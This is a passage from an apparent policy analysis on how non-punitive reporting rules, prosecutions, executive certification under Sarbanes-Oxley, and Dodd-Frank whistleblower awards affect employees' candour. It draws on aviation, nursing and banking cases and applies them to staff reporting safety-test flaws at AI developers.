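People often quote those two numbers together, but Naviair itself warns against comparing them, because the law obliged controllers to report many events that they had never had to report before. It suggests looking only at losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Controllers had to report those under both systems and had been punished for them under the old one. Hudson gives the figures as about 15 a year before the law and 40 to 50 a year two years after it came in. (GAIN Working Group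 E dates the higher figure to the first year.)

Near-miss reports from Danish air traffic controllers roughly tripled after Denmark introduced non-punitive reporting. This is the best figure in the debate, but the numbers are small and come from a single employer. If the true number of near misses stayed about the same, controllers had been hiding roughly two out of three. Pilots' reports also rose, by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark submitted to the UN's aviation body.

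Immunity was only one of several changes. Controllers could now be fined for not reporting. Naviair briefed them all on the new system, let them report from any of its computers, and hired a team of six to investigate reports and tell controllers the results. As SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains, a pilot's report about a controller's mistake would not incriminate the controller as long as he reported the same event. A controller who expected the pilot to report therefore had a strong reason to report quickly too. Because the law removed the threats of both discipline and prosecution, the figures can't show which threat had discouraged reporting.

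Changes in the number of reports did not always reflect changes in candour, either. Christensen shows that reports of private aircraft straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The authority had traced the problem largely to one airport with a complicated layout and had run a campaign against it, so the fall probably reflected fewer incidents.

### The Schiphol prosecution

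On 10 December 1998, in fog at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a Delta Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. An assistant controller, who had no radar screen, had misjudged where the tow was. A trainee had then seen it at the runway's edge on his own screen, assumed it had finished crossing, and cleared the Delta jet for take-off. His coach was busy supervising the rest of the tower. The buttons that controlled the runway's stop lights were new and badly labelled.

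Dutch air traffic control (LVNL) investigated a 1998 incident at Amsterdam Schiphol involving a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 and made 23 recommendations, all about equipment, staffing and procedures. But the prosecutor charged three people with providing air traffic control dangerously, an offence that does not require intent. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), a judge acquitted one of them, an assistant, in August 2001 and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

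Controllers' incident reports fell by half over the years of the case. Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, told the prosecutors' symposium in 2024 that staff had refused to report on themselves. He recalled them reasoning, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

The 50% figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. Every account seems to trace back to LVNL, which was furious about the prosecution, and none gives yearly totals. The accounts also differ on what fell and when. LVNL (2024) dates the drop to after the 2002 convictions, while Flight International in 2004 linked it to the start of the prosecution. Brüggen spoke of serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself, a narrower category than safety reports in general. Without the totals, nobody can check whether the fall began with the charge or the verdict, or how much the number had varied before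 that.

Some evidence still points to the prosecution as the cause of the fall in reporting. A European official told Flight International that no comparable fall had appeared across Europe, which makes a Europe-wide cause unlikely, though many countries kept poor counts. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon quotes LVNL's head as saying "We are still suffering because of it". Brüggen's controllers also directly gave the reason one would expect if prosecution discourages reporting.

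If the figure is roughly right, controllers seem to have reacted to the possibility of being charged at all, since nobody was hurt at Schiphol, nobody went to prison, and nobody ended up paying a fine. A legislature that tried to protect candour by choosing a lighter penalty for researchers might therefore achieve very little.

The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, has never accepted that the case did only harm. She told the same symposium that it was the solid start of just culture in the Netherlands, and that she had to act because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. LVNL thought she should have charged the organisation itself, which had trained the controllers and installed the buttons.

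Both sides later settled on rules that LVNL has used since January 2007. Prosecutors do not charge people over unintentional, non-negligent breaches that prosecutors know about only from a mandatory report. If they have grounds for a case, such as gross negligence, they may use the report as evidence against others but not against the person who wrote it. Prosecutors also meet the industry four times a year to discuss which conduct should be prosecuted. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and that its reporting culture is now excellent, though it gives no figures for the recovery in reporting.

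LVNL also describes its own experience as still one of the few reported cases of its kind among air traffic organisations. Other obstacles to reporting were common, and repealing criminal laws would not remove them. EUROCONTROL's 2005 report treated fear of prosecution as a main legal impediment, but when its researchers visited organisations in a dozen countries, they found that a weak safety culture was the biggest inhibitor. Staff feared blame, heard nothing back after reporting, or found colleagues unsympathetic. Some employers suspended controllers during every investigation, which cut their pay.

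### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

The best-known American prosecution of a medical mistake, that of the nurse RaDonda Vaught, caused a great deal of alarm, but there is very little data on whether it reduced reporting. On 26 December 2017, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Vaught went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was due for a scan. She could not find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, overrode the cabinet's controls, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

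Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she understood it. The hospital dismissed her and did not report the error to the state, although it should have. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip the following year. Prosecutors charged her in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The jury had heard a recording of her interview with state investigators, in which she described what she had done. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

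Whether a just culture would have protected her is debatable. Nurses routinely overrode the cabinet, which helps her case under the substitution test. But she did not heed warnings on the drug, and she had to mix a powder with liquid although the sedative she wanted came as a liquid.

The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would make nurses afraid to report errors, and many nurses said they would be afraid themselves. These are predictions, and a nurse answering a question about the case has nothing at stake. A nurse who has just given the wrong drug might report it despite what she told a pollster, because the patient may need an antidote, the drug cabinet has logged what she took, and her employer can dismiss her for hiding the error. She might still stay silent about a near miss that nobody else saw, which no survey would pick up.

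A count of reports would also have to allow for how little hospital staff reported before. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff did not think they were supposed to report most of the rest. If reports from Tennessee hospitals fell after March 2022, researchers would need to compare them with reports from other states, because the pandemic was also disrupting staffing and record-keeping. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law shielding health workers from criminal liability for errors, except in cases such as gross negligence, so researchers could compare its hospitals' reports with those of neighbouring states to test whether protection from prosecution increases reporting.

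### Bankers and the Senior Managers regime

The Schiphol and Nashville cases both involved people at the bottom of the hierarchy. In banking, Britain has focused on senior managers instead. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had first meant to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but it put the burden of proof on regulators before the regime started.

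The same reforms created a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. It applies to a senior manager who makes, or fails to stop, a decision that causes the bank to fail, if he knew of that risk and his conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of him. Nobody has faced trial for it.

Under this offence, a risk analyst's warning would count against a banker, as the researcher's email would against her vice-president, because it would show that the banker knew of the risk. The crime might therefore encourage bankers to avoid learning about risks, but the civil duty discourages this. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts, because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from its supplier that the supplier was ready.

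The regime did not stop Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, from trying in 2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit he knew. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. A personal duty therefore does not ensure that an executive will welcome bad news, though the fine may have deterred others from trying to identify informants.

The two main official reviews, by the conduct regulator in 2019 and by the Bank of England's supervisors in 2020, relied heavily on accounts from banks and their managers. Most firms in the second review thought the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this, and neither review compared the number of concerns staff raised before and after 2016. The regime is therefore weak evidence on whether exposing executives makes staff more candid or silences them.

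### Who made the mistake and who made the decision

The Dutch and Danish figures concern people who could be punished for an error they were being asked to report. The controller who would not write himself a ticket was protecting himself, not his manager. Most AI proposals would instead punish the person who decides to release or keep running a dangerous model, and the FRONTIER bill would punish only wilful breaches of an order. A researcher who had no part in the flaw does not incriminate herself by emailing the vice-president about it. Nothing in the aviation counts suggests that she would stop reporting because he could go to prison, and if she did stop, it would be because of how he treated her.

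That separation is easier to write down than to apply in a research team. Even at Schiphol, one of the three defendants was the trainee's coach, who was also supervising the tower. Suppose the leader of a six-person team that tests models for dangerous biology designed half the tests, wrote the summary for the release meeting, and had a vote there. If a flaw turns up in her tests, she is the person who erred, the person who ought to report it, and one of the people who decided. A law that exposed "decision-makers" to prosecution would give her the same reason to stay silent that the Dutch controllers had, and she knows more about the danger than the executives above her.

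Removing names from safety reports, as NASA does, would help an employee at an AI developer less than it helps a pilot. It works when thousands of reports come in from all over the country. If only six people have ever run a particular test, everyone at the company can guess who wrote a report about it.

The Dutch and Danish rules suggest two ways of protecting her anyway. Under the Dutch rule, her report could not be used as evidence against her but could be used against the vice-president, so it would keep its leverage. It could also be used against her five colleagues, who might then stop talking to her. The Danish rule would protect each of them who reported the same flaw in time, but it would let more people off. Its deadline would need changing, since two aircraft come too close at a particular moment, while a bad test can go unnoticed for two years. The FAA's deadline, which can run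 from when a person should have become aware of a violation, would suit her better.

Either protection would have to exclude decisions made after the report. If the team's leader disclosed the flaw on Thursday and voted on Friday to release the model unchanged, the vote would be a new decision made with full knowledge of the flaw, and no just-culture policy would cover it.

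## Sarbanes-Oxley: signed certifications, hotlines and protection from retaliation

The Dutch and Danish controllers were reporting their own mistakes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is closer to what AI legislators have in mind, because it both threatened chief executives with prison over what they signed and protected employees who told them the truth. The Act covers accounting at publicly traded companies rather than dangerous products, but no other law has combined these two measures for so long.

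Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had published false accounts for years. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron accountant, warned the chief executive, Ken Lay, first in an anonymous letter and then in person. The law professor Richard Moberly writes in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012) that her supervisor tried to fire her, and that Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could. They replied that neither Texas nor federal law protected her. Senators later blamed a "corporate code of silence" for letting the fraud continue.

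### What the Act requires

Five sections of the Act affect what employees tell their bosses.

| Section | Who it binds | What it does | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | They certify each annual and quarterly report, and the controls behind it | Usually a civil case by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| 906 | The same two officers | They certify that the report complies with securities law and presents the finances fairly | Up to 10 or 20 years in prison |
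| 301 | The board's audit committee | It must accept accounting complaints, including anonymous ones from employees | The company can lose its stock exchange listing |
| 806 | The employer | It may not punish an employee for reporting suspected fraud, even to her own supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay and other damages |
| 1107 | Anyone | No one may retaliate against a person for giving police or prosecutors truthful information about a federal crime | Up to 10 years in prison |

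Section 906 carries the longest prison terms. According to FindLaw's text of *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The difference is puzzling because both offences require this knowledge. If courts read "willfully" as the Supreme Court did in *Bryan*, the longer term would apply to an officer who also knew that signing was unlawful.

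On its own, section 906 would give an executive a reason to avoid bad news, since he commits no crime if he believes the accounts. Section 302 counters this by also requiring the officers to state that they have designed controls to make sure that people inside the company tell them material information, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers. An executive who doesn't know that the accounts are false still knows whether he has set up those controls.

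An AI law could copy this pairing. Before each release, the vice-president would sign one statement that he knew of no failed safety test and another that staff had a working way to tell him about failures. The first statement alone would make the researcher's email unwelcome, but the second would make it dangerous for him to discourage her from sending it. Sarbanes-Oxley, though, attaches the heavier penalty to the statement about the accounts, so the part that encourages candour is weaker. One law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argues for extending criminal punishment to reckless executives, which would reduce the advantage of not knowing.

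Section 301 lets employees bypass executives. Moberly argues that earlier complaint systems failed partly because managers blocked or filtered employees' reports, and that a direct line to independent directors avoids this. Section 1107 punishes retaliation most harshly but covers the fewest warnings. It would not have helped Watkins, who warned her chief executive, and it would not help a researcher who emails only her vice-president.

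### Signatures further down the company

The chief executive of a large company cannot check every sale it records. By October 2002, less than three months after the Act became law, lawyers were publishing advice such as Business Crimes Bulletin's *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions* (2002). Many companies began asking divisional managers and accountants to sign their own quarterly statements, called sub-certifications, which the Act does not require. The signer typically confirms that her unit's figures are right and that she knows of no fraud, and lists any exceptions.

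Sub-certification can make speaking up easier. Many of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared being called troublemakers. When everyone has to answer the same question on a form, a nervous employee has a routine way to raise a problem. If she knows of one, she can no longer stay silent without signing something false.

The same form moves risk down the hierarchy. An accountant who discovers her own error from last year must now confess it or sign a statement that could become evidence against her. The researcher whose old tests missed the pathogen flaw is in the same position. Meanwhile, the executive collects clean statements that support his claim that nobody told him anything. No one appears to have measured whether the form made staff more or less candid. At an AI company, much would depend on the wording. Staff could quickly sign "I know of no failed tests", but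 would find it harder to leave "list the three results that worry you most" blank.

### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy, who had co-founded the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with the certification crime. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that, according to the finance magazine CFO, put as much as $2.7 billion of fake revenue on the books over six years.

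HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he had at first refused to sign the new certification in August 2002. Colleagues persuaded him to sign, and the following March he went to the authorities. This is a rare case in which the new requirement seems to have made a subordinate resist, though his resistance did not stop the false report. Smith had already taken part in the fraud, so reporting it to the government also meant confessing.

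Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him and were lying to shorten their own sentences. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. In June 2005, on the 21st day of deliberations, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including three of false certification. Many legal observers had thought his case ideal for prosecuting the new crime, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Judges later sentenced Smith to 27 months in prison and his predecessor as finance chief, William Owens, to five years.

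Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts but not that he knew they were false. To prove that, prosecutors needed the same kind of evidence they would have needed without the Act. They had witnesses and secret recordings, but apparently nothing like the memo that set out Bill Ross's warnings to Don Blankenship at Massey. Even with the certification crime, prosecutors may still need an employee's written warning to show what an executive knew.

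Prosecutors have seldom used section 906, and they rarely needed it. In 2007 the Justice Department counted 1,236 corporate fraud convictions over five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents. The charges it listed were mostly older ones, such as securities fraud, insider trading and obstruction of justice. Executives had good reason to fear prison in those years, but mostly because of laws that already existed when Enron was publishing false accounts.

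Employees could make that threat worse. Call, Martin and colleagues found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) that penalties were larger and prison sentences longer in cases that involved an employee whistleblower. Few of these employees had started the case. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), the researchers classed only 13 of the 148 in the sample as tipsters, and much of the benefit came after regulators had begun investigating. Employees may be readier to come forward in serious cases, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. Still, a boss who ignores a warning has to consider that its sender may later explain it to investigators.

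### How employees' retaliation claims fared

An employee who thinks her company has punished her for reporting fraud must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rules look generous to her because she has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway.

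Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined every decision from the Act's first three years. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative judges at the Labor Department heard 93 appeals and found for the employee in six. The department's review board then overturned three of those six, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*.

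Most of the claims failed before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected two-thirds of cases, and the judges rejected 95%, because the employee had missed a procedural rule or the claim fell outside the Act's terms. A third of those who lost before the judges had missed the 90-day deadline for complaining. Others worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, or had reported fraud that did not specifically concern securities. When the judges ruled on causation, employees won 55.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% at OSHA. Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof.

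Employees then fared worse. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2008, OSHA found for the employer 488 times in a row. By the end of 2011, employees had won 1.8% of 1,260 decisions. Government auditors reported that between a third and a half of the investigators had received no training on the Act. They also reported that OSHA got no new resources for protecting whistleblowers between 2003 and 2009, despite hundreds of extra cases.

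A low win rate does not prove that the Act failed, because nobody knows how many complaints deserved to succeed. Another 318 cases settled before a decision, and if all of them counted as wins, employees would have succeeded in about 22% of cases. But an employee deciding whether to email her boss sees the published decisions, not the confidential settlements. A 3.6% chance of recovering everything would reduce the researcher's expected cost of retaliation in the earlier example from $40,000 to about $38,600, which would hardly affect her decision.

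Congress and the Supreme Court have since fixed some of this. In 2010 Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days and extended the Act to subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Court held that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The case involved two people who worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees of their own, so a narrow reading would have protected almost nobody who knew how they operated. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar protection for outside evaluators of AI models, as well as criminal penalties for retaliation.

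*Murray v. UBS* (2024) involved a different certification. SEC rules required Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him in 2012, despite a recent strong performance review. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove the bank meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove this. He only had to show that his complaint contributed to the dismissal, and the bank could still win by showing that it would have dismissed him anyway.

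The ruling matters for the researcher because bosses seldom write down why they are firing someone. But Murray's case continued, and in February 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial over another part of the jury instructions. Employees now have a better legal test, but a scientist who depends on a salary may reasonably care more about how long a case can take.

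### Whether more bad news got through

The Act might still have helped by making other employees more willing to speak, even though many lost their claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, compared who exposed large frauds before and after the Act. They collected 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it.

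Of the frauds that outsiders or employees revealed, employees exposed 18% before the Act and 13% afterwards. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. The fall in employees' share is weak evidence that they became less willing to speak, because their share could fall just because auditors caught more. The sample also contains only 27 employee cases, and the percentages imply that only four or five came after the Act.

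The study also records who made a fraud public, not who reported it internally. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Watkins, with exposing Enron. An employee whose warning persuaded her company to correct its accounts quietly would not appear in the study.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their work. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law offers a share of the money recovered from fraud against the government, and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested whether regulation or flatter hierarchies explained the gap and concluded that neither did. Money seems to have motivated employees to report fraud more than the promise of keeping their jobs.

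Surveys of employees do not show a steady effect either way. Moberly cites the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit that regularly surveyed private-sector workers. Among those who had seen misconduct, 64% said they reported it in 2003, 53% in 2005 and 65% in 2011. Executives faced prison for false certifications throughout, so that threat alone cannot explain both the fall and the recovery. In one experiment, finance professionals who had read about the Act's protections were much more likely to say they would report a fraud, even when retaliation was probable. However, they risked nothing by saying so, and they had not been told how rarely employees won.

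In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), protecting whistleblowers increased reports of misbehaviour but also led to unfounded claims. Those claims made the players acting as prosecutors less willing to investigate, so protection deterred less misconduct than it otherwise would have. This result resembles Takáts's model, in which banks report so much that their reports stop being useful.

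The 2008 mortgage crisis is a harder test of whether the Act gave employees leverage, because chief executives were by then signing certifications every quarter. The investigative reporter Michael Hudson found more than 60 employees of 20 financial institutions who said they had reported mortgage fraud internally. Richard Bowen, a vice-president at Citigroup, said he had warned its officers and directors while the share of defective mortgages in his division rose as high as 80%. If these accounts are right, employees spoke up and their bosses did not listen. But bad loans do not automatically make a financial report false, so an executive could ignore a warning about mortgages without thinking that it affected the reports he certified.

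### What companies do with their hotlines

Section 301 created a large record of internal reports, most of them unrelated to accounting. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies from NAVEX Global, which sells the reporting systems. Of these, 54.9% concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress required the channel.

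Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines. Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures for an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used the system, roughly the difference between a typical company and one in the top sixth. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

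Companies that used internal reporting systems heavily were more profitable, and those whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings used them less. These findings make it hard to treat a large number of reports as a sign of a troubled company. They don't show that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. The systems' vendor supplied the data and benefits from the findings, though that does not make them wrong.

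*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) found that 71.5% of people who made reports gave their names, so most did not use the anonymity that Congress had provided. Reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines, apparently because some employees write a vague first message to see who replies and tell the rest in conversation. A vice-president at an AI developer who dismisses "you should look at the biology numbers" as too vague to act on may be missing an especially useful kind of report.

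Executives don't always want such messages. Many leadership teams told compliance officers that their goal was zero reports, according to NAVEX's *Research*, a repost of the academics' summary. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the system exists. Stubben and Welch also note that managers may fear a digital record that their opponents could demand in court. This version of the silencing argument starts with the managers.

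### What the signature changed in published accounts

If certification made executives demand the truth from their staff, published accounts should have improved. Some evidence comes from June 2002, before the Act, when the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their companies' recent reports were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted to these certifications, so investors apparently learned little from them.

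Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act companies relied less on accounting estimates to inflate their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending near the end of a quarter. An executive can honestly certify profits raised this way. Similarly, a vice-president who had to certify that a model had passed all its safety tests could order fewer tests.

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found a result that is worse for candour. Among companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak internal controls, those that had admitted the weakness beforehand were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and lose senior managers than those that had not. Arlen's liability enhancement effect would predict this, since admitting a problem without fixing it left a record that others could use. A manager who noticed the pattern would have reason to prefer that his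 staff found nothing.

### Separating prison from the rest

The effects of the Act's different parts are hard to distinguish because the parts were introduced together. Auditors also got a stricter fraud standard in October 2002, lost much of their consulting work for clients, and had just seen the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapse over Enron. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

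The auditors still have the best claim to credit. The share of exposed frauds that they brought to light quadrupled, and several of the reforms gave them new duties or more independence from the executives they were checking. Protection from retaliation deserves little credit for its first decade, when employees almost never won their cases, although some may have spoken up because they believed it would protect them. Hotlines bring in a great deal of information, but the evidence that they prevent trouble is only correlational.

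The threat of prison for a false certification clearly changed procedures, since executives would hardly have asked so many subordinates to sign statements without it. It is unknown whether the threat also improved what those subordinates told them. These studies contain no evidence that employees went quiet because their chief executive could go to prison, but the studies were not designed to detect that, and chief executives already faced prison under older fraud laws.

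All listed companies have had to provide the criminal certification since 2002, but regulators kept postponing the outside audit of internal controls for companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. If researchers could compare hotline reports from companies just above and below that line, a difference would reflect the audits rather than the threat of prison.

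## Dodd-Frank: paid reports to the regulator and what they did to internal reporting

Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees who were punished for reporting misconduct a right to get their jobs back, but they seldom did. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which the SEC also pays people whose tips lead to successful cases. Companies feared that staff would take problems to the government instead of to their managers.

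### How an employee earns an award

The SEC pays a whistleblower only if she volunteers original information, which must come from her own knowledge or analysis, before investigators ask for it. The information must lead to a case with sanctions of more than $1 million. She receives between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If a company owed $20 million and paid only $15 million, her award would be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million.

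She would probably get the higher figure. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the Commission presumes a 30% award when that amount would be $5 million or less, unless she took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with her company's own reporting system. Taking part does not rule out an award, but it can reduce one, as it did for four people in fiscal 2025. Unlike antitrust leniency, an award does not give immunity from prosecution.

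An employee can hide her name even from the SEC if a lawyer submits the tip for her, though she must identify herself before she is paid.

Business groups wanted the SEC to require employees to report inside the company first. The SEC refused, but it wrote rules that reduce the disadvantage of doing so. Suppose an employee tells her compliance department about a fraud on 1 March, and a colleague tips off the SEC on 1 April. If she goes to the SEC by 29 June, within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on 1 March, ahead of his. If the company investigates and reports the fraud to the SEC, she also gets credit for anything it found that she didn't know. Using the internal system can raise her award percentage too.

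Officers, compliance staff and auditors generally can't claim an award for information they learn from an internal report. Some become eligible 120 days after telling their supervisor or the company's senior lawyers, which gives the company time to act. A vice-president who received the researcher's email could not simply pass its contents to the government for an award.

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The first case, in 2015, concerned the engineering company KBR. Its investigators had made employees sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing their interviews without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had actually stopped. The rule covers private companies as well. In 2023 the SEC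 fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up any award. (The non-disparagement agreements that AI companies have used raise the same issue.)

### Awards and enforcement in 2026

The SEC published its latest whistleblower report on 16 November 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). Payments more than doubled from the year before, while the SEC brought fewer cases. The table's figures for cases and sanctions come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

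| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Paid to whistleblowers | People paid | Enforcement actions | Sanctions ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | 456 | $2.7 billion, as the SEC adjusts it |
| 2026 | More than $158 million | 65 | 348 | $1.1 billion |

The SEC pays awards months or years after a case, so the fall in enforcement may not have affected whistleblowers yet. The agency also lost 17% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The SEC's enforcement director wants the division to do more, with a focus on fraud and charging individuals.

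The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, but few people received anything like that. By early August, three people had received nearly 90% of the year's money so far, and 14 of the 25 whose awards were public had received less than $500,000, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. (Despite the article's title, the average at that point was about $3.5 million, well above 2025's $1.25 million.)

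The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Only 11% of tips concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the subject on which an employee's inside knowledge would matter most. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year. An employee who sent a tip would therefore probably receive no money, but would have a small chance of a large award.

The Justice Department has its own program, which covers some crimes that other award schemes miss. It began as a three-year pilot in August 2024, so it will end in the summer of 2027 unless the department extends it. According to whistleblower.law's *DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Program*, a tipster can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million that a company forfeits and up to 5% of the next $400 million, a maximum of $50 million. Prosecutors don't have to pay anything, however strong the tip. The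 Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page covers subjects such as bribery, healthcare fraud, sanctions and fraud against the United States, but not unsafe products or AI. When the department last updated the page, on 31 July 2026, two years after the launch, it still described the claim forms as "available soon". (The $1 million antitrust award came from a separate program.)

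### Whether staff went around their bosses

In its annual reports from the later 2010s, the SEC responded to companies' fears by reporting that about 80% of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter within the company. The figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes people who had said nothing but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. It also covers only award recipients, a few dozen people a year, and employees who tipped off the SEC but received no award may have behaved differently.

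The False Claims Act, the older federal law against defrauding the government, provides a better test. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used 5,138 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. In those years, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that made suing more lucrative in their regions. One, for example, allowed damages larger than the amount in the original complaint. The study compared changes in the affected courts with changes in courts elsewhere.

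Lawsuits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts. Dey and colleagues found no increase in the share filed by employees who had told nobody at work. That share should have risen if larger rewards had led employees to bypass their managers. They estimate that the share who had reported internally fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. They had few cases to measure this with, since the 1,335 employee lawsuits with usable documents average less than one per court per year.

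The extra lawsuits do not seem to have been frivolous. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case in the affected courts, and joined and settled slightly more of the cases. The outcome was milder than the flood of useless reports in Takáts's banking model, perhaps partly because suing takes years and a lawyer's time, whereas a bank can file a form on a customer with little effort.

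Even so, the lawsuits can't show what happened to internal reports in general. An employee whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to sue, and nobody knows whether larger rewards made such cases more or less common.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

In 2018 the Supreme Court gave employees a new reason to report outside their companies. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Dodd-Frank would have let him go straight to federal court, usually within six years, and claim double back pay.

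In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Somers could not use Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the SEC could not override that definition with a rule protecting people who reported only internally. An employee who reports only to her boss can still use section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but she has 180 days to file a complaint, and employees have fared poorly under that section.

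A careful lawyer would now tell an employee to send the SEC her evidence before she confronts her manager, or on the same day. The manager can still receive her warning, but he loses the chance to deal with it before the SEC hears, and he may be more guarded if he suspects the SEC already knows. Tips to the SEC rose after the ruling, but they were already rising, and nobody appears to have measured how many employees changed the order in which they reported.

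### What happened to the people who reported

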